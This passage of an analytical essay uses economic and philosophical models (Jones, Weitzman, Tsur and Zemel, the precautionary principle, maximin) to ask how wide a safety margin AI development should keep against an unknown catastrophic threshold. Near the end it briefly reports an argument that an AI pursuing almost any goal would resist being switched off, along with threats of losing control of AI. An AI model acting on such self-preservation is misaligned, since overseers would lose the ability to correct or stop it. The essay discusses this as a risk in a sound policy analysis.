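Population size and the rate at which society discounts the future both cancel out of the simple version, since they multiply the gain and the loss equally. In the version with infinite wealth, the discount rate matters. Giving more weight to the future reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. If ordinary growth would eventually make people almost as well off, AI's contribution is largely a head start, whereas extinction takes away the whole future. (Jones finds that society should accept much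 larger risks if AI also greatly lengthens lives, because the ceiling on the benefits of wealth does not apply to extra years.)

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion about AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. With realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity may prefer to go without such AI if the risk of extinction cannot be brought to zero. This changes only if utility has no ceiling. Their agreement with Jones is weaker support than it seems, because both results depend on that ceiling. The argument for a ceiling is that, without one, enough promised wealth could justify almost any risk of extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. But economists estimate risk aversion from choices about ordinary incomes, and those choices are weak evidence about the value of a world thousands of times richer.

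The right margin also depends on people's incomes and on who receives the gains. In Jones's model, the value of a year of life rises faster than consumption, so people in poor countries have more reason to accept risk for rapid growth than people in rich ones. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that can block AI development at some cost to themselves, while AI's owners stand to profit from it. Sufficiently risk-averse households block it even when the owners' profits would be large enough to compensate them. If people could insure themselves in advance against every outcome, the same households would let it go ahead. Part of the disagreement over where to stop may therefore be about who will share in the benefits. A developer who counts only total wealth will choose too narrow a margin for people who expect to receive little of it.

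Jones's rule treats the danger as fixed, but society can also pay to reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even without counting future generations.

### Ignorance does not supply a prior

Philosophers use the term "principle of indifference" for the reasoning that somebody who knows nothing should use an even prior. But a prior is even only relative to a chosen scale, and different scales give very different margins.

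Suppose that training runs up to 10^26 FLOP are safe and that the threshold certainly lies below 10^30. A developer is considering a run of 10^27. If every additional FLOP is equally likely to be the one that crosses the threshold, the risk is the share of the range that the run would use up:

(10^27 − 10^26) / (10^30 − 10^26) ≈ 0.09%

If every tenfold increase is equally likely to contain the threshold, the run covers one of four such increases, and the risk is 25%. Both developers have spread their beliefs evenly over the same range, yet one's estimate of the risk is nearly 280 times the other's. To be worthwhile, the larger run would have to increase the world's value by a third in the second case, while an increase of less than a thousandth would be enough in the first.

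The upper end of the range has a large effect too, although nobody knows where to put it.

| Threshold certainly below | Risk of going to 10^27, even in FLOP | Risk of going to 10^27, even in tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 9.1% | 50% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 0.09% | 25% |
| 10^36 FLOP | About one in a billion | 10% |

Spreading the probability evenly over tenfold steps is more reasonable than spreading it evenly over FLOP. An even spread over FLOP places 90% of the probability between 10^29 and 10^30, which amounts to being confident that the threshold is far away. Developers also tend to think of progress in multiples of compute, because adding 10^26 FLOP to a run of 10^26 doubles it, while adding the same amount to a run of 10^29 makes almost no difference. This second reason, though, depends on knowing how AI systems improve, which a truly ignorant person would not know. If capability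 rises in jumps, or if a particular ability makes catastrophe possible, the probability should cluster around certain levels of compute instead.

A prior over compute also goes out of date as training methods improve, and 10^26 FLOP is then no longer a safe starting point. A developer could correct for this by measuring compute as the amount today's methods would need to reach the same capability, but this requires another uncertain estimate.

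Anyone who presents a margin calculated from expected value should state the prior, justify it, and show how the margin changes under other priors. A margin that changes little across several plausible priors deserves more confidence than one that depends on a single prior, which is why some decision rules use a set of priors.

### From cakes to aquifers

Economists studied unknown limits long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 1976, Murray Kemp posed the problem as how to eat a cake of unknown size, where the cake stands for a natural resource such as an oil deposit. *Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown Size* (Kemp and Long, 2007) explains that someone who does not know how much is left must be cautious, and that the right amount of caution depends on the hazard.

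*How to eat a cake of unknown size* (Kumar 2005) works out what this means for different priors. The eater weights the pleasure of each bite by the probability that the cake lasts that long, which is the factor 1 − F in the stopping rule. If the hazard rises as the cake disappears, the best plan is eventually to eat more and more slowly. The eater should keep a steady pace if the hazard is constant and speed up if it falls. So the shape of the prior determines whether the eater should become more or less careful the longer the cake lasts.

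The cake analogy fails for AI in two ways. An AI developer who stops can keep using what already exists, while someone who stops eating gets nothing more from the cake. Reaching the end of the cake also does not take away the pleasure of earlier bites, whereas a developer who crosses the threshold loses everything already built.

Coastal groundwater is a closer match. Tsur and Zemel (2002), in *Endangered aquifers*, consider a manager who pumps fresh water from an underground reservoir beside the sea. If the water falls below a certain level, seawater rushes in and ruins the supply, but the manager does not know that level. The manager can stop the decline at any time by pumping only as much as rain replaces.

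If the manager knew the threshold, the best plan would never cross it, so the size of the damage would not affect the plan. When the threshold is unknown, the damage matters, and there is a range of water levels at which the manager should keep the level where it is. *Accounting for global warming risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996) found the same kind of range for greenhouse gases in the atmosphere.

The ten-unit example has such a range as well. A developer who starts at level 0 should advance to 2.5. Suppose another developer reached level 4 before doing any calculations, and no catastrophe followed. Advancing further isn't worthwhile, because the gain is one ninth per unit and the hazard is one sixth. If the threshold takes effect at once, everything up to level 4 has proved safe, so retreating would give up 20 per unit without avoiding any danger. The second developer should therefore stay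 at 4, even though going there deliberately would have been a mistake.

The expected-value calculation challenges MIRI's proposal to limit training to well below today's frontier. If existing models are safe, as MIRI believes, the calculation supports a freeze at the frontier rather than a return to weaker models, unless there is some other reason not to stay there. MIRI can point to improving training methods, which allow more capable models to be built within any fixed compute limit. Another reason would be that a catastrophe takes time to appear, since the lack of one so far would then be weaker evidence that existing models are safe.

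A freeze also gives no protection against a danger that chance can trigger at any level. Tsur and Zemel analyse this case separately, using a hazard that continues even when the water level is steady, much like the state hazard in Gan's model of AI. No range of levels is then safe to stop at, and caution is worthwhile only to the extent that it reduces the risk. If the hazard is the same at every level and the damage is total, the manager should pump *faster* than if there were no danger, to extract as much water as possible before losing the reservoir.

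### Why creeping forward doesn't help

If the threshold is fixed and crossing it is immediately fatal, advancing in small steps is no safer than going straight to the chosen level. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) proves this for a company deciding how many notifications to send to the users of an app. More notifications bring in more revenue, but each user has a hidden limit and turns notifications off for good if the company exceeds it. The company's best policy is to choose one number at the start and never change it, rather than to start low and raise the number gradually for as long as the user stays.

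If AI development never goes backwards and the world receives the value of its current level each year, the expected value in any year is v(x) × (1 − F(x)), where x is that year's level. The same level maximises this product every year, so any year spent at a different level lowers the expected total. In the ten-unit example, a developer who spends the first year at level 1 has an expected value of 108 for that year, against 112.5 at level 2.5. If that developer later moves up to 2.5, the chance of having crossed the threshold is still 25%. Discounting doesn't alter the result, because it changes how much each year counts but not which level is best in that year.

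In this model, taking small steps gives the developer no useful information. As long as nothing happens, the developer learns only that the threshold lies further ahead, and the original plan already chose each next step on that assumption. Once a catastrophe happens, it is too late to use the information. Johari and Schmit show that a constant level is still close to the best policy if the threshold varies slightly from one period to the next.

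If the threshold moved to a new random place every year, a level that was safe one year might not be safe the next. A developer who stayed at 2.5 would face a 25% chance of ruin each year. Under the even prior, Johari and Schmit's formula for this case gives a development level of 0 unless the developer values each year less than half as much as the one before. The 25% margin therefore makes sense only if humanity takes the risk once.

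Going slowly can still be worthwhile when crossing the threshold leaves somebody able to respond. Rogers (2013), in *Managing ecological systems with unknown threshold locations*, found that managers of lakes and other ecosystems who take the value of information into account will generally run a greater risk of crossing a threshold to learn where it is. If a lake fills with algae, its manager can still use what was learned. Johari and Schmit also look at users who sometimes ignore an excessive notification instead of turning them all off. When most excessive notifications still make users turn them all off, and the company cares enough about the future, it should start below the best constant level and move up only if the early responses are good. For AI, the value of gradual progress therefore depends on whether failures short of catastrophe would give warning, or on whether developers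 would use the extra time to make the next level safer.

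## Setting a limit on the probability of ruin

Maximising expected value in the ten-unit example means accepting a one-in-four chance of losing everything. People who reject that gamble can set a limit on the probability of ruin and compare the benefits of progress only across levels of development that stay below it.

Ruin is a loss from which nobody recovers. A gambler who loses nine tenths of a fortune can win it back, but one who loses all of it cannot place another bet. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that losing an entire system is likewise far worse than ten times the loss of a tenth of it, because the survivors of a partial loss can rebuild. They treat permanent harm as infinite, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite gain. They would therefore severely limit genetically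 modified crops, which can spread out of control, but weigh the harms and benefits of small-scale nuclear power in the usual way, because its accidents stay local.

The infinite total is the weak part of the argument, because benefits can also last forever. If each unit of progress adds 20 a year forever, the total gain is infinite too. We then have to compare the size of the gain with the size of the loss, which leads back to expected value. But Taleb and colleagues also have an argument that does not need infinity.

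### Repeated gambles and a single threshold

A risk that seems reasonable once will seem just as reasonable the next time, so small risks can accumulate. If each step carries an independent 1% chance of ruin, the total chance of ruin is about 39.5% after 50 steps (1 − 0.99^50) and 95% after 300. At the one-in-ten-thousand risk that Taleb and colleagues use, it reaches 50% after about 6,900 steps. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to AI. Its example is a hundred rounds of Russian roulette with a million dollars for each round survived, where raising the prize to a billion would not change the outcome.

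This arithmetic holds only if every round is a new gamble. With a fixed threshold, the total risk of going to level x is F(x), however many steps the developer takes and however long they take. Under the even prior, advancing to level 1 carries a 10% chance of ruin. If crossing the threshold causes ruin immediately and the developer reaches level 1 safely, staying there for fifty years adds no further risk. An independent risk of 1% a year would accumulate to more than 39% over the same period.

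Economists who study natural resources make the same distinction. *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems* (Margolis and Nævdal, 2004) separates catastrophes that can strike at any moment from those triggered by crossing an unknown threshold. Similar equations describe both kinds, despite their quite different physical meanings.

The objection helps only a developer who stops. Fifty steps of a tenth of a unit lead to level 5, where the chance of ruin under the even prior is 50%. That is worse than fifty independent gambles at 1% each, because each step's hazard rises as the untested range shrinks. The argument from repetition also still applies to Gan's state hazard, which can bring a new risk every year that a system stays in use.

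A limit on the probability of ruin therefore has to cover all steps combined, not each step separately. Suppose a company approves a step whenever the chance of crossing the threshold on that step, given that everything so far was safe, is no more than 1%. Under the even prior, the first step can be a tenth of a unit long, and each later step must be slightly shorter than the one before. After fifty approvals, the company is at level 3.95 and the total chance of ruin is over 39%. After 300 approvals that all followed the rule, it is at level 9.5 and the total chance is 95%.

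### A ceiling on the total

The usable rule is to choose the highest level x at which F(x) does not exceed a fixed limit. This table shows where development stops under this rule in the ten-unit example.

| Highest acceptable chance of ruin | Even prior | Early prior | Late prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |

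With a 1% limit and the even prior, development stops after 0.1 units and leaves 9.9 unused. The expected value there is about 101, compared with 112.5 at level 2.5, so the limit lowers expected value by about a tenth of what the world is worth today.

In return, the developer can handle doubt more sensibly. Under expected value, a 50% chance that no threshold exists raised the acceptable risk from 25% to 37.5%. Under a 1% ceiling, the same chance moves the stopping level from 0.1 to 0.2, but the risk stays at 1%. Safety research likewise lets developers go further, but not take a larger total risk.

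The limit must also apply to the total probability of ruin, counted from the original starting point. A developer who reaches level 0.1 safely could say that the risk is now in the past and claim a new allowance of 1%. Each new allowance would look reasonable, but together they would recreate the step-by-step rule. The limit works only if surviving a step does not restore the allowance already used, although new evidence about the threshold may justify changing the prior.

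A limit on the probability of ruin still requires a prior over the threshold's location, so a low limit can seem stricter than it is. In the earlier example of a threshold between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP, a 1% limit allows a run about 10% larger than 10^26 FLOP if the prior gives equal probability to each tenfold increase in compute, but about 100 times as large if the prior is uniform over FLOP.

### How regulators choose an acceptable risk

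Engineers often express a margin as a safety factor, the ratio of the load at which a structure fails to the heaviest load it should carry. MIRI's tenfold compute margin resembles a safety factor of ten, but MIRI measures it down from models it believes are safe rather than from a known point of failure, so the true factor is unknown.

Regulators also set target failure rates. Koessler and colleagues report that under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain, the risk from a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death a year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, regulators commonly require operators to keep reducing it until the cost becomes "grossly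 disproportionate" to the benefit.

These limits suit accidents that society survives. At the permitted rate, airlines would expect about one such failure in a billion flight hours, and investigators could learn from it. After human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the failure or tighten the limit.

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways that regulators choose a limit. Some look at the risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving. A few weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied another industry or country. Copying doesn't settle the limit for AI, because existing limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in a hundred billion.

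Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, suggests in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* that humanity would accept an extinction risk of about one in 100 million a year as reasonable. He contrasts this with estimates such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25%. Russell's figure is a hundred times stricter than the one-in-a-million yearly risk of death that many regulators allow for an individual. But the Swiss standard for tunnels and fixed installations is stricter still, rejecting any risk above one in a billion a year even for an accident that kills 1,000 people.

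Weighing costs against benefits leads to a very different number. In Jones's model of AI-driven growth, a total extinction risk of about 4% was acceptable even with fairly strong risk aversion. Most of the gap comes from the benefits, since no tunnel could produce growth of 10% a year. Koessler and colleagues think that cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. But a ceiling set this way only restates the expected-value answer, so it is useful mainly as a commitment. A company that fixes its limit before it sees the risk estimate for a valuable new model has less opportunity to decide afterwards that the estimate was acceptable.

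Compliance with a very low limit is also impossible to verify. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) explains that nuclear engineers break a disaster down into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each, and combine them. This method assumes that analysts can identify most of the ways a system can fail, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI in an open-ended world. Suppose the limit is one in a million and an analysis puts the risk at that level, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true risk is 10%. The overall risk is then at least 0.1%, a thousand times the limit. With analyses of that quality, developers can stay within the limit only by not advancing.

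AI companies have hardly begun to set numerical limits on the probability of ruin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores are based on written policies, which may differ from what the companies do.

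Many companies instead judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they choose inconsistent baselines. The method can also fail in the same way as the 1% rule for each step. If the baseline is what rivals have already released, each new model may add little risk and then become part of the baseline for the next. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release decision, but a margin against ruin needs a fixed baseline.

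### The safe minimum standard

Conservation policy has a limit that does not depend on an exact probability. In 1952 the economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a *safe minimum standard* for resources that people can use freely up to a point but that may collapse beyond it. To save a species, for instance, a government might set a minimum breeding population, a minimum habitat area and a limit on human activity there.

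Many economists distrusted the idea because it seemed to abandon weighing costs against benefits. According to Margolis and Nævdal, Richard Bishop defended it in the 1970s by arguing that planners who don't know the probabilities should minimise the largest possible loss. After critics found cases where letting a species die out was clearly better, Bishop added that planners should drop the standard when its cost was "intolerably" high, but nobody could say how high that was. A similar exception for AI would leave the hardest part of the decision open, because the two sides disagree about the cost of stopping.

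Margolis and Nævdal show that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can lead to a safe minimum standard. They look for the point where risk begins, which lies before the point of collapse, and ask when a manager should refuse to go past it. The manager needs only lower bounds on how serious the catastrophe would be and on how strongly the risk grows beyond the point where it begins, rather than a full prior.

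In the ten-unit example, risk begins at level 0, and a hazard of at least 20% per unit from there on would be enough to justify staying. The even prior does not meet this condition because its hazard starts at 10%. For AI, using such a condition makes the argument for stopping depend less on an exact prior, but anyone making that argument must still defend the claim that danger rises steeply just beyond today's frontier, which deep uncertainty alone does not establish.

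Governments can also create thresholds that don't exist in nature. Margolis and Nævdal give the example of the US Clean Air Act, under which local authorities risk losing control of their development policy if pollution exceeds a federal limit. The authorities therefore have good reason to keep pollution below the limit by some margin, even if the harm from it rises gradually.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

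The economist Martin Weitzman reached a conclusion close to that of Taleb and colleagues by a different route. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asks how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. The answer depends on how poor the future might be, because an extra unit matters more to people who have almost nothing. If C is future consumption as a share of today's and η (eta) measures risk aversion, the extra unit is worth 1/C^η. With η = 2, halving future consumption makes the unit worth four times as much.

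Weitzman finds the expected worth by multiplying this value at each level of consumption by the probability of that level and adding up the results. Suppose that the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that its spread is known. As outcomes get worse, their probability then falls faster than the value of the extra unit rises, so the total is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate gives the distribution a *fat tail*, which means that the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly. The value now rises faster than the probability falls, so the total is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the total remains infinite.

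Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. To keep the total finite, he sets a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from the value society places on its own survival. If survival is worth 100 times present consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level. If it is worth 1,000 times present consumption, the minimum is about 0.1%. The total then depends heavily on a value nobody knows. Weitzman names "runaway computer systems" among a handful of catastrophes that may be comparable to climate change. He also asks whether the principle would freeze all progress if taken literally, and admits that he does not have the full answer.

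The climate economist William Nordhaus thinks that the theorem rests on special assumptions. One is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumption, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus argues that real societies tolerate a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it is extremely expensive.

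The tail must also be fat enough relative to people's risk aversion. In a simplified version of the model, Nordhaus shows that the total stays finite as long as risk aversion is less than k + 1, where a larger k means a thinner tail. He gets a k of about 3 from falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, so risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is higher than economists normally observe. These data are useful evidence about wars and economic collapses but weak evidence about AI, because none of those countries experienced a catastrophe that ended everything.

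Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He wrote that economists can remove the infinity by putting a bound on the losses, but they are left with a very large number whose size depends on obscure choices about where to cut off the tail. He wanted to keep cost-benefit analysis without giving the impression that it was precise. The two ended up closer than their argument suggests, as Nordhaus concludes in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply.

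The ten-unit example avoids the infinity by giving the catastrophe a value of 0, the kind of choice Weitzman warns about. If the catastrophe's value is −L instead, the next unit at level 0 is worthwhile only when its hazard is below 20 / (100 + L). That limit is 20% when L is 0, 1% when L is 1,900, and 0.01% when L is 199,900. A limit on the risk of another unit therefore implies a value for ruin, and whoever sets the limit can check whether they agree with that value.

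Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies. An enormous expected loss helps people decide what to do only if they can do something about it. He suggests repeating an analysis with rarer and rarer disasters to see whether the best decision stops changing. In the ten-unit example it does, because level 0 is safe. As L grows, the value of avoiding ruin rises without limit, but the best decision is eventually just to stay at level 0.

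### When every option carries some risk

A rule that no chance of ruin is acceptable is useful only when at least one option is completely safe, because otherwise it rules out every option. Treating ruin as infinitely bad does not help, since the expected loss is then infinite whether the chance of ruin is 1% or 99%. The essay on LessWrong acknowledges the problem and allows extinction risks that are taken to deal with other extinction risks, such as nuclear war.

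Suppose that humanity faces a 0.1% chance of ruin every year from causes other than AI, or about 9.5% over a century. Now suppose that an advance in AI carries a one-time 1% risk of ruin but halves the yearly risk from everything else. The total over the century falls to about 5.8%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the absolute rule can forbid the safer choice. The rule would also forbid going without the advance, so it cannot rank the two options.

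One fix is to choose the option with the lowest total probability of ruin. This ranks the options, but it would give up every benefit of a technology to reduce a one-in-a-billion risk slightly. Another fix is to ignore risks below a certain probability. Taleb and colleagues do this when they treat natural variations as having practically no chance of ending life, since the Earth has survived trillions of them. Weitzman rightly objects that such cut-offs are arbitrary, but a rule without one would forbid almost everything.

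Regulation of British nuclear plants uses two risk limits, and choosing their values is the arbitrary part of this approach. With an upper limit of 1% and a lower limit of 0.01%, a developer in the ten-unit example could advance freely to level 0.001. It could continue to 0.1 only after taking every precaution whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If staying at level 0 already carried more than a 1% risk from other causes, every option would exceed the upper limit. The developer would then have to estimate the total risk of stopping and the total risk of going on, and compare them.

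## Applying the precautionary principle

Any limit on the probability of ruin depends on a prior, and people who distrust every available prior often turn to the precautionary principle. The principle grew out of environmental regulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how regulators often disregarded possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, because nobody had proved a causal link. By the time the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Lawyers and philosophers have since turned "better safe than sorry" into many different rules, some of which set no margin for AI development while others forbid every further step.

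### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only versions

The most common form of the precautionary principle is the weak one, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, applies it only to cost-effective measures. The philosopher Steel reports in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that critics call the weak form true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions.

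Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, ignorance is not a reason to wait. This isn't quite trivial in the AI debate, since the legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), wants to postpone regulation aimed at existential risk until regulators know more. But a government that accepts the weak form could still halt development at level 0 of the ten-unit example, halt it at level 5, or only pay for more research.

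The strong form of the principle forbids a step until somebody has shown that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, moves in this direction by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The UN's World Charter for Nature goes further and states that activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand the potential harm.

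In the ten-unit example, the strong form of the principle stops development at level 0, because no developer can prove that the first unit is safe without entering it. A regulator who had demanded such proof ten years ago would probably have blocked today's models, which MIRI believes are safe.

Other versions apply only to catastrophes, and support for them is growing, according to *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024). In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2006) proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay now for an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, governments could register chips and set up inspections so that they could halt training quickly, without yet ordering a halt. This would shorten the stopping distance, but it helps only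 if governments learn of the danger in time, which they may not if the threshold is hidden and crossing it has immediate effects.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also proposes special precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probabilities. The first two are mistakes in applying expected value, so correcting them would not change the decision of a developer who had already calculated the stopping level of 2.5. Only the missing probabilities could justify a wider margin.

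### Maximin

Many philosophers who want a more exact rule use maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. In the ten-unit example, the worst outcome at level 0 is 100. At level 1, the world is worth 120 if the threshold lies further on and nothing if it does not, so the worst outcome is 0. The worst outcome is also 0 at every other level above 0, including 0.001, so maximin forbids any advance.

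This reasoning does not use the probability of crossing the threshold, so the answer would be the same if the chance were one in a billion. It would also be the same if each unit added a million instead of 20, or if crossing the threshold reduced the world's value only to 99. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how odd this can be with two options, one worth 7 or 6 and the other worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

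Like an absolute ban on ruin, maximin cannot rank options that all carry some chance of ruin. If there is even a remote chance that today's AI leads to ruin, level 0 is no better under maximin than any higher level. If an earlier level, −2, is worth only 60 but is certainly safe, maximin would require retreating to it. Unlike expected value, the rule can therefore support MIRI's proposal to limit training to well below the frontier. But the same reasoning would require a further retreat as soon as somebody raised a remote doubt about the safety of level −2.

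When options are compared by their worst outcomes, an obvious way to limit the influence of far-fetched possibilities is to give them less weight. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) tried this by multiplying each outcome's value by a number that expresses how fully the decision-maker counts it as possible. This fails if every outcome is worth more than zero. An outcome that the decision-maker has ruled out gets a weight of zero, so its weighted value is also zero. It then becomes the worst case for every option, and all the options tie.

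### Gardiner's conditions

Gardiner (2004) defends maximin only in cases that meet three conditions taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose otherwise. Gardiner later added that the threat must be realistic.

Gardiner argues that climate change meets the conditions, partly because the estimated cost of stabilising emissions was only about 2% of world output. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Gardiner quotes, calculated that at this cost Americans' income would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

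**No reliable probabilities.** Experts disagree widely about the chance of extinction from AI, and the two even priors for a threshold between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP gave very different risks for the same training run. But rough bounds may be enough to make maximin unreasonable. For a run only 1% larger than 10^26 FLOP, the same two priors give risks of about one in a million and one in a thousand. The condition therefore fits a leap to superintelligence much better than it fits a slightly larger model, although enough small increases add up to the same leap.

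*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to focus on the worst case. One is pessimism about unclear probabilities, and the other is the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. Better forecasts would weaken the case for a wide safety margin only for people whose caution comes from unclear probabilities.

Extinction and permanent loss of control are plainly unacceptable outcomes. The principle also requires that stopping guarantee an acceptable outcome, which is harder to satisfy. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates the problem with a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save the lake but would harm animals that drink from it. If the lake is doomed anyway, adding the chemical means that the lake dies and the animals are harmed too. This is worse than the worst case of doing nothing, so maximin recommends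 leaving the lake alone.

A halt to AI development could fail in the same way. If a secret project crossed the threshold anyway, people would suffer the catastrophe after giving up years of AI's benefits. Maximin would then count against the halt. Gardiner's conditions therefore support only a halt that reliably works, and forbidden research on algorithms would be hard to detect even under MIRI's proposed treaty.

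**Little concern for further gains.** This is the hardest condition for AI to meet, but there is some support for it. In Jones's model, an average American with fairly strong risk aversion has little to gain from even infinite wealth. MIRI's treaty would also leave existing models in use, and a temporary halt would postpone gains rather than cancel them. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them.

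But a long halt would cost far more than 2% of output if AI could bring the rapid growth that Jones considers. People who are poor or seriously ill may not regard the guaranteed minimum as acceptable, and some would die while waiting for treatments. Aldred's interpretation avoids comparing these gains with extinction, but applied strictly, it would forbid even a one-in-a-billion risk. The condition probably holds for comfortable people considering a short delay, but not for many others considering a halt of several decades.

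According to Hopster, scholars of precaution agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precaution. The philosopher David Resnik judges this by scientific considerations such as coherence, explanatory power and analogy, and holds that a threat can be plausible without being probable. Druzin and colleagues argue that an AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not achieve the goal once switched off. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

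The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed such dangers as "imagined threats of machines run amok". The lack of a past example is weak evidence against them, because a system could cause this kind of catastrophe only if it were capable enough to prevail over people. For the same reason, the threat is realistic for systems far more capable than people, but much less so for any given new model.

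Even where all four conditions hold, maximin may add little. Steel objects that the conditions make the decision easy, so even rules that often conflict with maximin agree with it. If each unit of progress in the ten-unit example added 5 instead of 20, the first unit would offer a gain of 5% at a hazard of 10%, and expected value would also recommend staying at level 0. The rules differ when the gains are large, but that is when people are least likely to care little about them. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects more broadly that several precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong.

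### When stopping could also be disastrous

When every option is dangerous, the precautionary principle has the same problem as an absolute ban on ruin. Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, argues that being cautious about everything means "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". Stronger AI might escape human control, but halting its development might leave people without a defence against a future pandemic, or start a war between the countries enforcing the halt and those resisting it.

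Sunstein does not reject precaution against catastrophes, although opponents of AI regulation often rely on his criticism of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues point to a passage in *Laws of Fear*, his book on the principle, where he accepts that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" when a risk may be catastrophic and its probability is unknown.

Steel considers several ways out of the paralysis and finds most of them inadequate. Requiring a minimum level of evidence does not help if the dangers of acting and of not acting both meet it. Looking only at the danger under discussion leaves out other important dangers, as when a doctor prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection and ignores the spread of resistant bacteria. Putting avoiding harm ahead of doing good, as other philosophers propose, does not resolve the paralysis either, because a government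 may cause harm by imposing a regulation.

Steel's solution is to make the precaution proportionate to the threat. Anyone who applies the principle must first specify a version that states how strong the evidence must be, how serious the harm must be, and which precaution follows. Proportionality then has two requirements. *Consistency* rules out any precaution that the same version would forbid, and *efficiency* favours the less costly of those that remain. Steel adds that these comparisons must not become an excuse for endless delay.

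A rule that bans everything that could possibly cause extinction is inconsistent, because it would also ban a worldwide halt to AI development, which could possibly cause extinction too. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a narrower version, which would phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could cause catastrophe. This version can support limits on AI as long as there is no equally plausible mechanism by which the limits could cause catastrophe. A short pause meets that condition more easily than a halt lasting decades, because a longer halt leaves more time for other disasters to occur.

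Steel does not derive a numerical margin, but the ten-unit example shows how wide a margin the two tests would allow. Suppose a version of the principle forbids any course with more than a given chance of ruin, and stopping anywhere in the first unit carries a 2% chance of ruin from disasters that stronger AI would have prevented.

With a limit of 1% and the even prior, this version forbids developers both to go past level 0.1 and to stop there. With a limit of 5%, it allows them to stop, and the efficient choice is the highest permitted level, 0.5, because stopping earlier gives up more benefits. The strictest limit that passes the consistency test is 2%, which puts the stopping level at 0.2 and leaves 9.8 units unused.

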